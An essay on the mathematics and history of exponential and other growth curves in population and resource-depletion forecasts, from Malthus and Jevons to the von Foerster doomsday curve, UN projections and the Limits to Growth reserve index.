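# Exponential growth in resource-depletion and population models, and whether either side of the growth debate has justified it

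## What makes growth exponential, and two ways of concluding that it is

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so each increase is proportional to the level already reached. A town of 10,000 people growing at 2% a year gains 200 people in the first year, while a city of a million growing at the same rate gains 20,000. Forecasters have often assumed that population, energy and mineral use, and economic output grow this way, and both sides of a long dispute over whether material growth can continue have relied on that assumption.

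Critics of growth argue that it must soon stop because demand that rises by a constant percentage will exhaust any finite stock. In *Chapter One of The Essential Exponential! For the Future of Our Planet*, the physicist Albert Bartlett blames people's failure to see this on "our inability to understand the exponential function." Defenders of growth argue that it can continue because new technology keeps enlarging the stock of resources people can use, an argument presented by Econlib, an online economics library.

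### Growth by a constant percentage

Let x be the level of some quantity, t the time in years, and r the growth rate, meaning the increase per year divided by the current level. Growth is exponential when r stays the same:

dx/dt = rx

Here dx/dt is how fast x is rising. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718.

*The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the critics' best-known book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), illustrates exponential growth with a $100 deposit at 7% interest. The interest is $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and $8.01 in the third, because the bank adds each year's interest to the balance before calculating the next. The balance grows by a factor of 1.07 every year, so after t years it is 100 × 1.07^t dollars, with time in the exponent. If the bank adds the interest in n equal instalments a year, the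 yearly factor becomes (1 + 0.07/n)^n, which approaches e^0.07, or about 1.0725, as n grows.

Only exponential curves satisfy the equation. If x is any solution, the derivative of x·e^(−rt) is rx·e^(−rt) − rx·e^(−rt), which is zero. The product therefore stays at its starting value x₀, so x = x₀e^(rt). A calculus textbook from Macmillan states that a quantity's rate of change is proportional to its level if and only if the quantity follows an exponential curve. To show that growth is exponential, it is therefore enough to show this proportionality, and anyone who asserts exponential growth is also asserting the proportionality, whether or not they realize it.

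Setting e^(rT) equal to 2 gives the doubling time, T = ln 2/r, or about 0.693/r. With the rate written as a percentage P per year, that is roughly 70/P years, the form Bartlett applies to resource consumption in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 7% doubles in about ten. The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting level, so at the same growth rate a rise from one million tonnes to two million takes as long as a rise from one billion to two billion. Ten doublings multiply the level by 1,024, which takes about 350 years at 2%.

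Taking logarithms turns the solution into ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r, which gives a quick visual test for exponential growth. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, explain that when an epidemic's case numbers grow exponentially, they lie along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while a downward bend means that growth is slower than exponential.

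### Slower and faster curves

Exponential growth is one member of a family in which the speed of growth depends on some power p of the level:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^(p−1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as x rises. If p equals 1, it stays put, and if p is above 1 it climbs. In terms of r, now the growth rate at the start only, the solution for any p other than 1 is

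x(t) = x₀[1 + (1 − p)rt]^(1/(1−p))

and the growth rate after t years is r/[1 + (1 − p)rt].

When p = 0, the level grows by the same amount each year, however high it is. This is additive growth. If a miser adds $10 a year to a hoard, the hoard never stops growing, but its growth rate falls from 10% a year at $100 to 1% a year at $1,000.

When p is between 0 and 1, the yearly increase grows as x rises, but less than proportionally. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015) work out two cases in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*. When p = 1/2, the level rises with the square of time, and when p = 2/3, it rises with the cube. Each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1/2 and a starting growth rate of 2% a year, the first doubling takes 41 years, the second 59 and the third 83.

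Economists have tended to pass over this middle ground. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, a lecture note on growth theory, shows that a single equation covers everything from exponential growth down to complete stagnation, provided that p may also go below zero. Groth, Koch and Steger (2024), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, object to the habit of treating exponential growth and stagnation as the only two possibilities. They suggest counting a path as regular if its growth rate declines in proportion to the growth rate itself. Every curve in the family passes that test with a factor of 1 − p, and the exponential is simply the case where the factor is zero. (Growth theorists also use an exponent of this kind, φ, for how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge.)

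When p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve reaches infinity after a finite time, 1/[(p − 1)r] years. At p = 3/2, again starting from 2%, this takes 100 years. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 100 years.

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time. No population or economy can do that, so the curve can describe one only for a while. Groth rules out exponents above 1 for that reason. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths, also excludes them. *Local Quasi-Exponential Growth Models* (2025), a paper on tumours in mice, allows them temporarily.

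A temporary growth pattern can last a long time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity in late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reviews the curve's record. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, its projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to go wrong only around 1993. World population is now a little over eight billion. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In a similar later study, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette put the date when the curves for population and economic output go to infinity at 2052, plus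 or minus ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked, in 1970, and interpreted the date as a change of regime.

### A curve with a ceiling, and how the curves compare

None of the curves so far has an upper limit. The logistic curve does:

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling on x, and a is the growth rate when x is tiny compared with K. The growth rate is a(1 − x/K), which falls linearly as x rises and reaches zero at K. While x is a small fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly increase grows until x reaches half of K and then shrinks, which gives the curve its S shape.

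In the table every curve starts at 100 with a growth rate of 2%. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 500.

| Curve | Level after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Growth rate after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (p = 0) | 120.0 | 200 | 300 | 1.0% |
| Slower than exponential (p = 1/2) | 121.0 | 225 | 400 | 1.3% |
| Logistic (ceiling 500) | 121.5 | 233 | 376 | 1.3% |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 122.1 | 272 | 739 | 2.0% |
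| Hyperbolic (p = 3/2) | 123.5 | 400 | infinite | 4.0% |

After ten years the highest curve is less than 3% above the lowest, so no one could distinguish them using census or mining data with errors of a few per cent. After a century the exponential curve is about two and a half times as high as the additive one, and the hyperbolic curve no longer has a meaningful value.

The curves' growth rates diverge sooner than their levels do, but a single measurement of the growth rate may not be enough to tell the curves apart. At year 50 the logistic curve and the curve with p = 1/2 are close in level and are both growing at 1.3%. At year 200 the logistic curve has reached 487 and is close to its limit, while the curve with p = 1/2 has reached 900 and has no limit. To tell them apart at year 50, a forecaster would need to know how the growth rate had been changing as the level rose, and random variation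 in the data easily hides that.

Chowell and Viboud tested how much a small error in p affects forecasts. They simulated 500 outbreaks of a disease with p = 0.96, just below the exponential value, fitted an exponential to the first 15 days of each, and used it to forecast the next 15. The forecasts soon diverged from the simulated outbreaks, because the growth rate in the simulation equation falls from 40% a day at the start to 32% by day 15 and 27% by day 30, while a fitted exponential has a constant rate. Extending the fitting period from 15 days to 25 made the estimate of the initial growth rate more biased.

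### Derived and fitted exponentials

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote a short note, *On Limits to Growth* (September 1973), in reply to the book *The Limits to Growth*. He saw two ways of concluding that a quantity is growing exponentially.

One way to conclude that growth is exponential is to show from theory that the quantity grows in proportion to the amount present, which gives a derived exponential. McCarthy thought this could be done for populations with abundant resources, and for industrial economies with abundant resources and a supply of workers to draw from farming or unemployment. McCarthy also thought it could be done for a firm that is small compared with the economy around it, but the 1979 version of *On Limits to Growth* limits the last case to firms with a technological advantage.

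The other way is to draw an exponential through past data, which gives a fitted exponential. McCarthy put the curves for energy use in this class and called the choice of an exponential "to some extent an arbitrary decision", since other kinds of curve would fit just as well. The table supports this and, if anything, understates the problem, because all its curves start at 2%, whereas someone fitting a curve to data can also adjust the starting rate to bring the wrong curve even closer. Epidemiologists now make much the same distinction. Mechanistic models start from how a disease spreads, while phenomenological models, as *Characterizing two outbreak waves of COVID-19 in Spain using phenomenological epidemic modelling* explains, reproduce the pattern in the data without a mechanism behind it.

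A derivation of exponential growth depends on conditions that a forecaster can check. The Macmillan textbook derives exponential population growth from the fact that every organism can reproduce, and adds that the argument may fail once organisms compete for food or mates. A forecaster who relies on this argument knows to watch for such competition. An exponential that is only fitted to past data comes with no such conditions, and the only reason to expect it to continue is that it has continued so far.

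A derived exponential can still be wrong. McCarthy warned that either method misleads "if done blindly": a model that leaves out some limit will match the data perfectly until the limit takes effect, as it does when bacteria reach the edge of the Petri dish. The premise can also be wrong from the start. In standard epidemic theory, early exponential growth follows from the assumption that the population mixes freely. Viboud and colleagues estimated p for 20 outbreaks and found an average of 0.61, with a range from 0.14, for Ebola in the Bomi district of Liberia in 2014, to 0.98, for the influenza of 1918 in San Francisco. They suggest that clustered contacts and changes in behaviour kept many of the outbreaks from growing exponentially. Their estimates are often imprecise, though. For the Guinean district where the West African Ebola epidemic is thought to have begun, the 95% interval for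 p ran from 0.31 to 1, so the data were consistent with both exponential growth and far slower growth.

Both camps in the growth debate therefore need to explain why growth would be exponential. *The Limits to Growth* offers a mechanism. More people have more children, and more factories produce more of the goods needed to build factories. McCarthy doubted that industry would keep growing this way, because he expected investment to stop once people had enough. The economist Robert Solow, whom Spodek quotes at length in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth*, complained that the doom in such models was "more nearly an assumption than a conclusion", because it follows almost at once from assuming growing consumption and a finite stock.

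The defenders' argument, in Econlib's version, is that the effective stock of a resource grows in any year when new knowledge adds more to its prospective output than people use up. This leaves open whether knowledge will keep meeting that condition as demand doubles every few decades. To justify projecting exponential growth in population, resource use, output or technology, either side must show a mechanism that keeps each increase proportional to the level, and show that the conditions for it still hold, because an exponential curve can match the past without such a mechanism.

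## Population: the argument that people multiply in proportion to their numbers, and the record

The case for exponential growth is clearer for population than for any other quantity in the growth debate. Children come only from existing people, so if birth and death rates stay the same, a population twice as large gains twice as many people each year. Whether population grows exponentially therefore depends on whether those rates stay constant.

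### Malthus's two ratios

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave the argument its best-known form in 1798 in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. He held that a population grows in a geometrical ratio (exponentially) when nothing checks it, multiplying by the same factor in every period, while food grows only in an arithmetical ratio (additively), gaining the same amount in every period.

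Malthus argued that population multiplies because the children added in one period become the parents of an even larger number in the next. He took his rate of growth from the United States, where land was cheap, people married early, and the population had doubled in 25 years, growing about 2.8% a year. He thought an unchecked population would grow even faster, since every known society had some people who put off marriage for fear of poverty.

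Malthus's most detailed figures are for New England. He gives 21,200 settlers in 1643 and half a million people in 1760, and he believed that more people had left the region than had arrived after the first settlement, so the growth came from births. That is about four and a half doublings in 117 years, or one every 26 years. He concluded that the settlers had doubled their number every 25 years "all along". That doesn't follow, because many rising curves pass through the same two points, including a straight line that adds about 4,100 people a year.

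His other American figures show how much the rate varied. In the back settlements, where everyone farmed, the population doubled every 15 years. Along the coast it took 35 years, and in some of the ports the population was not growing at all. Malthus took this as proof that people multiply faster where room and food are plentiful, and it is decent evidence for that. But although he had a mechanism for exponential growth and a plausible rate, he had not shown that any population was growing exponentially.

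Malthus had much less evidence about food. He allowed that Britain might double its harvest in 25 years, but called it "impossible to suppose" that the harvest could double again in the next 25, because that would contradict everything people knew about land. He therefore assumed that the harvest would rise every 25 years by an amount equal to the present one, though he thought even this far too generous. Starting with seven million people and enough food for them, he calculated that after a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. For the whole world, the ratio of people to food after three centuries would be 4,096 to 13.

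Malthus knew that food had kept up with people in America. He compared new land to a large reservoir fed by a moderate stream. A growing population draws off more water every year, until the reservoir is empty and only the stream is left. His population ratio therefore comes from a country that had barely begun to plough its good land, but his food ratio assumes that the good land is already ploughed.

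The weakness of the food ratio matters less than it seems to, because a population cannot keep doubling every 25 years indefinitely if food grows at any lower rate, even exponentially. If food grew at 1% a year, the harvest after a century would be 2.7 times as large, but the population would be 16 times as large.

Malthus also never forecast exponential growth for a settled country, because he expected hunger, late marriage and vice to hold population to the pace of food. That expectation depends on a different claim, that population always increases where there is food for it, and the later history of the United States counts against that claim. By Malthus's figures, the thirteen states had about three million people before the War of Independence. Doubling every 25 years would have taken them to about 1.4 billion by 1997. *The World's Worst Population Problem (Is There a Population Problem?)*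 (Bartlett, 1997) gives the population as 270 million, growing by 1% a year, and a 2004 letter to Physics Today puts the rate without immigration at about 0.54%. Americans had not run short of food. Malthus had noticed that people postpone marriage to protect their standing, but he didn't expect such choices to slow growth this much when food was plentiful.

### What constant birth and death rates imply

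Malthus's ratio leaves out age. Only women of certain ages have children, so a young population grows faster than an old one with the same birth and death rates at each age. The mathematician Leonhard Euler, in the 18th century, and Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical demography, in the early 20th, worked out how a population grows when age is included. If the rates at each age stay constant and nobody moves in or out, the population settles into exponential growth (or decline), whatever mix of ages it began with.

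The derivation counts only women and girls. Let l(a) be the share of newborn girls who survive to age a, and m(a) the average number of daughters a woman has at that age. Mothers who are now aged a were themselves newborn a years ago, so the number of girls born at time t is

B(t) = Σ B(t − a)·l(a)·m(a)

with the sum running over all ages. Now suppose that births grow exponentially, as B₀e^(rt). Dividing both sides by B₀e^(rt) leaves

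1 = Σ e^(−ra)·l(a)·m(a)

This is the Euler–Lotka equation. The right-hand side falls steadily as r rises, so exactly one real growth rate satisfies it. An unusual starting mix of ages makes births rise and fall around the trend, but these swings shrink relative to the trend as long as women have children over a range of ages.

A small example uses steps of 20 years. Suppose 80% of girls survive to 20 and have 1.25 daughters each at that age, and 75% survive to 40 and have one more daughter each. Every newborn girl then accounts for an average of 1 daughter after 20 years and 0.75 after 40. If λ is the factor by which births grow in each step, the equation becomes

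1 = 1/λ + 0.75/λ²

and the solution is λ = 1.5, or just over 2% a year.

If this population starts with the most lopsided age distribution possible, 100 newborn girls and no older women, then births at 20-year intervals are 100, 175, 250, 381, 569 and 855. Starting from the initial 100, the successive growth factors are 1.00, 1.75, 1.43, 1.53, 1.49 and 1.50. After 120 years the growth is practically exponential.

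This result assumes constant rates, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect them. *Exponential Model*, a set of ecology lecture notes, lists identical organisms and a constant environment among the assumptions of the simplest population model. Euler and Lotka dropped the first assumption but kept the second. Peterson (1977), in *Population Growth in an Unlimited Environment (Exponential)*, notes that how long animals live and how many offspring they have at each age depend partly on their surroundings. If the women in the example have half as many daughters, λ drops to 0.91 and the population eventually shrinks.

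### Exponential growth as inertia

Some ecologists treat exponential growth as the default. One of them, Peter Turchin, proposed a law of population inertia in 2003. As the textbook chapter *Exponential growth and decay* states it, a population will continue to grow or decline exponentially without other forces. Turchin's law is modeled on Newton's first law, by which a moving body keeps its speed and direction until a force acts on it.

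The law helps ecologists explain what a population has done. When its growth rate changes, there must be a cause, which they can look for in food, predators, disease or crowding. Most of the rest of the textbook is about when the law fails.

The exponential law is much less useful for forecasting. Newton's first law doesn't imply that a thrown ball will fly off in a straight line, because gravity acts on the ball throughout its flight. Likewise, an exponential forecast needs a reason to think that birth and death rates will stay constant for as long as the forecast runs. The law also covers decline as well as growth, so anyone who used it in 1970 to project growth of 2% a year would now have to use it to project endless decline for every country with too few births to replace its people.

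For most of human history, the population growth rate was close to zero. If the species had begun with a single couple, it would have doubled only 32 times since, or about once every 30,000 years, according to *Population Ecology*, an online text. At the rate Malthus assumed for an unchecked population, 32 doublings would take 800 years. Births and deaths must have nearly balanced for almost all of the species' existence, and the growth of the 20th century was a rare exception.

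### Faster than exponential, until the 1960s

World population did not follow an exponential on its way up, either. *The Nature of Exponential Growth* puts it at about 0.5 billion in 1650, growing by 0.3% a year, and at 3.6 billion in 1970, growing by 2.1%. The doubling time fell from nearly 250 years to 33. The chapter calls this growth "super-exponential" and attributes it to medicine, public health and better ways of growing and distributing food, which cut death rates while birth rates fell only slightly.

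That explanation holds only until few people die young. Death rates then have little further to fall, and the growth rate can rise only if women have more children.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, took the rising rate as their starting point. They first derived exponential growth for a population in near-paradise, with unlimited food, no hazards, and constant fertility and mortality. Then they dropped the constant rate. Animals that compete do worse as their numbers rise, they argued, but people can communicate and form coalitions, so that humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition plays better. On that reasoning they let the growth rate increase with population. Their fit to 24 estimates of world population, the latest from 1958, gave the doomsday curve its formula:

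N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7%.

In the family of curves dx/dt = k·x^p, this is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.01. The growth rate doubles each time the population doubles, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. The coalition argument gives a reason for the rate to rise with numbers, but not for the size of the rise, which came from the data.

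The three were at least half joking. They ran the curve backwards and found that a lone "Adam" must have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They also wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death." They agreed with the optimists about food because, as far back as the data went, people had always found the technology to feed themselves.

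The table compares the formula with the record. The figures for 1650 and 1970 come from the 1972 chapter, and those for 2025 come from DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), which uses United Nations data.

| Date | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth rate | Growth rate in formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1970 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
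| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| October 2025 | 8.25 | about 160 | 0.8% | about 90% |

When the date itself arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.30 billion for July 2026.

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that as late as 1994, about halfway between the article and its doomsday, the world's population was ahead of the formula's schedule. The growth rate would have shown much earlier that the formula was failing. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3% a year, but Bartlett puts actual growth in 1997 at 1.6%. From about 2005 the formula required more than 4.6% a year, faster than the growth in Malthus's back settlements.

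Later work supports the shape of the curve more than its date. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fitted a hyperbola to the economic historian Angus Maddison's population estimates for the years 1 to 1973. The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation and goes to infinity in 2014. That year is well outside the margin of five and a half years that von Foerster and his colleagues gave, so their date was less precise than they claimed.

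Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, goes further and argues that an unchecked population grows hyperbolically rather than exponentially. If growth is hyperbolic with p = 2, then 1/N falls along a straight line. Straight lines through 1/N fit the 12,000-year record much better than the best exponential, which misses it badly. But Nielsen needs three separate lines, for 10,000–500 BC, AD 500–1200 and AD 1400–1950. Across the first break, the growth rate fell from about 0.25% a year to 0.07%. Choosing the breaks after seeing the data makes a good fit easier to get, and the estimates for the BC years are rough. The evidence against a single exponential is still strong, but the evidence that hyperbolic growth is a law of population is much weaker.

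### More people, more inventions

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer derived hyperbolic growth more carefully, in an argument that Korotayev and Malkov set out. Its first premise, from Malthus, is that whenever better technology raises incomes, population grows until income per head is back where it was. The second is that every person has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so more people means faster progress for everyone.

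Let T be the level of technology and let output be T·N^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per head is then T·N^(α−1). For that to stay constant, N must grow at 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of T. By the second premise the growth rate of T is bN, where b is inventiveness per person. Together these give

dN/dt = [b/(1 − α)]·N²

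This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting. A population ten times as large grows ten times as fast in percentage terms, so its yearly increase is a hundred times as large.

This makes the hyperbola a derived curve, with conditions that a forecaster can check. One condition is that inventions spread to everybody. Social scientists have objected that in the year 1000 the inhabitants of Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia could not share ideas, and Korotayev and Malkov concede that earlier modellers, most of them physicists, had no answer. They answer that most people lived in a belt from the Atlantic to the Pacific across which crops, the plough and ironworking did spread, ironworking within a few centuries. Tasmania, with about 4,000 people, made a negligible difference to the total. That is a reasonable defence for Eurasia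 and North Africa, which account for most of the total.

The derivation also assumes that the rate of invention is proportional to the existing level of technology, which growth theorists write as φ = 1.

Malthus's condition failed because incomes rose and people did not turn the gains into larger families. Korotayev and Malkov end their model in 1973 because world population was by then departing from the model's curve.

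### Slower than exponential, since the 1960s

According to the US Census Bureau figures in the letter to Physics Today, the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.2% in 1963–64. It has since fallen to about 0.8%, but the number of people added each year has changed much less. In 1970, a population of 3.6 billion grew by 2.1%, or about 76 million people. The yearly increase peaked at 87.4 million in 1989–90, fell to about 74 million in the early 2000s, and was 69 million in the year to October 2025.

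The time taken to add each billion shows the same thing. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, gives 130 years for the second billion, 29 for the third and 15 for the fourth. The next three took 13, 12 and 13 years. Under exponential growth, the intervals would have kept getting shorter.

For more than half a century, world population has followed a straight line more closely than an exponential. A forecaster in 1970 who assumed continued growth of 2.1% a year would have predicted 11.4 billion people by October 2025, nearly 40% too high, with the total then growing by 240 million a year. Adding a constant 76 million a year would have given 7.8 billion, about 5% too low.

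Linear growth is no better justified as a population forecast than exponential growth was. No obvious mechanism would add a fixed number of people to the world each year. The annual increase stayed level because the growth rate happened to fall about as fast as the population rose, and the increase has now begun to shrink.

Researchers still dispute why the growth rate fell. The usual account is the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow some decades later, as parents choose smaller families. Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue that the fall since about 1960 is evidence that humanity has exceeded the number of people the planet can sustain. Haubrock objected, among other things, to their use of logistic curves, which Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the 19th century, for a population whose circumstances keep changing. Bradshaw's side replies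 that the demographic transition is mainly a description of what happened, and that nothing in it requires the growth rate to fall. This is a fair point, because the growth rate would not change if births and deaths per thousand people fell equally. But a slowdown alone cannot settle the dispute, since crowding and a preference for small families would both produce one.

### Projecting by age group

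The 1972 chapter forecast about 7 billion people "in 30 more years". The world had about 6.1 billion in 2000 and reached 7 billion eleven or twelve years later. The forecast total was 15% too high, but the starting population of 3.6 billion was already known, so only the increase had to be forecast. The forecast increase was 3.4 billion and the actual one about 2.5 billion, so the chapter overestimated growth by more than a third.

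It also projected that the population would quadruple in 60 years, to more than 14 billion by the early 2030s, if death rates kept falling and birth rates fell no faster than before. Birth rates fell much faster, and the total will be nearer 9 billion.

One part of the forecast was right. The chapter stated that population could not level off before 2000, even if fertility fell as fast as the most optimistic assumptions allowed, because most of the people who would be parents in 2000 were already alive. That reasoning is based on the ages of people already born and doesn't depend on a constant growth rate.

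A population can keep growing for decades after its birth rate falls below replacement, a delay demographers call population momentum. Suppose the imaginary population from the Euler–Lotka example has settled into steady growth, with 150 newborn girls, 80 women aged 20 and 50 women aged 40, and everyone dies before 60. If women suddenly start having half as many daughters, too few to replace themselves, the total still rises from 280 to 308 after 20 years and 315 after 40, because the large generations of girls grow up and replace smaller ones. It then falls to 273 after 60 years. Extending the old exponential would have given 420 after 20 years and 630 after 40. A forecaster using the Euler–Lotka growth rate for the new birth rates, a decline of about 0.5% a year, would also have been wrong, because the decline takes 40 years to begin.

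The United Nations projects population in the same step-by-step way instead of fitting a curve to the total. For each country, it starts with the number of people of each age and sex. It uses death rates by age to estimate how many survive and birth rates by the mother's age to estimate how many children are born, then adjusts for migration. Then it moves everyone up in age and repeats the calculation. If the rates never changed, the projected population would approach the exponential of Euler and Lotka. The UN expects them to change, so its projections depend mostly on what it assumes about future births.

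The United Nations (2024) projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN projected a decade earlier. The UN Population Division still listed the 2024 projections as its latest in October 2026.

The projections have fallen from one edition to the next. According to Voronoi, a data graphics site, the 2019 edition projected that the population would still be growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion, while the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086.

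Some economists think the UN's population projections are still too high. *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, reports on a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author at Northwestern University. They estimate that women worldwide now have about 2.2 children each, or fewer, which is around the level needed to replace the population. They project that the world's population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. Among more than 200 countries and territories, they found none where the long decline in fertility had clearly stopped. They found the decline among poor and less educated people as well as rich ones.

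In 1960 von Foerster and his colleagues thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to bring the average family down to a little over two children. The world average is now about that, and the main uncertainty in the projections is how far below that level fertility will fall.

### The dispute over doubling times

In 2003 the journal *Population and Environment* published a debate about whether people who write on population should still speak of exponential growth. John Bermingham, of a Colorado population group, had proposed that they stop. *On Exponential Growth and Mathematical Purity* (Bermingham, 2003) restates his argument that, because demographers no longer project exponential growth for any nation, there is no reason to discuss it or quote doubling times.

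The biologist Robert Wyman (2003) called Bermingham "completely correct" that a doubling time calculated from one year's growth rate is wrong when the rate is changing. Bermingham wanted writers to give the percentage growth expected over 25 and 50 years instead, but Wyman pointed out that a doubling time can be calculated from any projection, including one in which growth slows.

Bartlett (2003) objected to the mathematics in Bermingham's paper. He said that Bermingham had described the rising growth rates before about 1970 as exponential growth and the falling rates since then as something else, and that many of the paper's suggestions were "contrary to established mathematics". Bermingham answered that he did not claim to be a scholar of mathematics and that none of the criticisms affected his two main points.

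Bartlett was right about the definition. A population whose growth rate keeps rising is growing faster than exponentially, so world population growth wasn't exponential before 1970 either. But this correction strengthens Bermingham's practical advice, because it rules out the one period in which the term seemed to fit. World population grew exponentially only in the weak sense that the growth rate changed little for a few years around its peak.

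The quarrel was over whether to read doubling times as arithmetic or as forecasts, as Bartlett's own use of them shows. In 1997 he put the world's population at 5.7 billion, its growth rate at 1.6% a year and its doubling time at 44 years. He warned that if the rate continued, the population would double before that year's students reached his age of 74. The arithmetic is correct, and it is a fair way to show that such a rate could not last. But readers could easily take it for a forecast, and as a forecast it fails, because twice 5.7 billion is 11.4 billion, about a billion more than the UN now expects the population ever to reach.

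## Critics of growth: exponential demand against a fixed stock

Malthus compared the growth of population with the growth of food. Later critics of growth made a similar argument about minerals and energy, which depended on consumption growing exponentially as well as population. In *The Coal Question* (1865), a study of how long coal could support British industry, the economist William Stanley Jevons tried to show that consumption would grow this way.

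### Jevons's law of social growth

Jevons thought that coal had replaced corn as the limit on Britain's growth, because the country now bought much of its food with goods made by steam power. Coal was also a harsher limit because, he wrote, a well-run farm gives the same crop forever, while a mine worked to the utmost begins to fail and eventually yields nothing.

He claimed that his principles had "the certainty of natural laws". The main one, his "natural law of social growth", assumes that children, on average, resemble their parents, marry at the same age and raise as many children, so if one generation doubles its numbers, the next will too. He extended this to everything else the parents did. If they doubled the use of iron, their children should double it again, unless their character or circumstances have changed.

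In Malthus's mechanism, people produce more people, but burning a ton of coal doesn't produce another ton. Similarity between generations doesn't show that coal use grows exponentially either. Children who resemble their parents might increase the nation's coal use by the same percentage as their parents did, or by the same number of tons, which would be additive growth.

Jevons saw that the argument about births was not enough, because it didn't cover the rise in coal use per head. Since the start of the century, Britain's population had about doubled while its coal use had grown eightfold, so use per head had quadrupled and accounted for about two-thirds of the growth rate of coal use. He expected existing uses of coal to become harder to expand, since railways and ships cannot keep doubling in size. But he saw no limit to new uses, because one invention promotes another. Ironworks, for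 example, need steam engines, which are themselves made of iron.

That is a real mechanism for growth, but it doesn't determine the rate. If each invention makes the next one easier, the rate might even rise. Jevons claimed only that nothing in principle prevented each generation from making as large a proportional advance as the last.

The iron records support Jevons well. British output rose from 17,350 tons in 1740 to about 4.8 million in 1864, and its average growth rate stayed between 3% and 8% a year in every interval he measured. The population figures support him less, because growth in England and Wales fell from 18% in the decade to 1821 to 12% in the decade to 1861. The number of people added per decade rose only from 1.7 million to 2.2 million, although the population had nearly doubled, so growth was closer to linear than to exponential. Jevons called the slowdown deceptive because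 the national figures combined stagnant farming counties with fast-growing industrial ones.

For coal itself, Jevons trusted only the figures for 1854 to 1863, which rose from 64.7 million tons to 86.3 million, an average of 3.26% a year. Growth between the boom years of 1854 and 1861 averaged 3.7%, and he settled on 3.5%. At that rate, yearly use would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961. Britain would burn about 100 billion tons in 110 years, more than the 83 billion that the geologist Edward Hull had estimated lay within 4,000 feet of the surface.

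Jevons offered this total "always hypothetically". According to The Victorian Web, the graph opposite his title page labels the extended curve a "supposed future consumption" and presents it as impossible. He concluded that Britain could not keep up its rate of increase for long, which follows from the arithmetic. He also concluded that fuel costs must rise, perhaps within a lifetime, enough to damage British industry. This second conclusion requires growth to continue until costs start to rise, and he based that expectation on ten years of coal figures, the longer records of other industries and an analogy with families.

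He also noticed that the size of the stock made little difference. If Britain had half as much coal again, he wrote, its growth would peak perhaps one generation later. Even this overstated the delay, because at 3.5% growth the extra coal would last less than 12 years.

### The exponential reserve index

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) turned this observation into an index. Reserves are the part of a mineral deposit that is known and profitable to extract at present prices with present technology. Dividing them by present annual use gives the static reserve index, s, the number of years they would last if use stayed the same.

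Suppose instead that use grows at a constant rate r. If present use is C, use after t years is Ce^(rt), and total use over T years is

∫₀ᵀ Ce^(rt) dt = (C/r)(e^(rT) − 1)

The reserves, which equal sC, run out when total use reaches them. Setting the two equal and dividing by C gives

e^(rT) = rs + 1

T = ln(rs + 1)/r

The book calculates T, the exponential reserve index, for chromium. Known reserves were 775 million tonnes and annual use was 1.85 million, so s is about 420 years. If use grows 2.6% a year, rs is 10.9, the logarithm of 11.9 is 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives a T of 95 years. With five times the reserves, rs is 54.6 and T is 154 years.

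The effect of a larger stock varies with the mineral, as these figures from the book show.

| Mineral | Projected growth in use per year | Static index (years) | Exponential index (years) | Exponential index with five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
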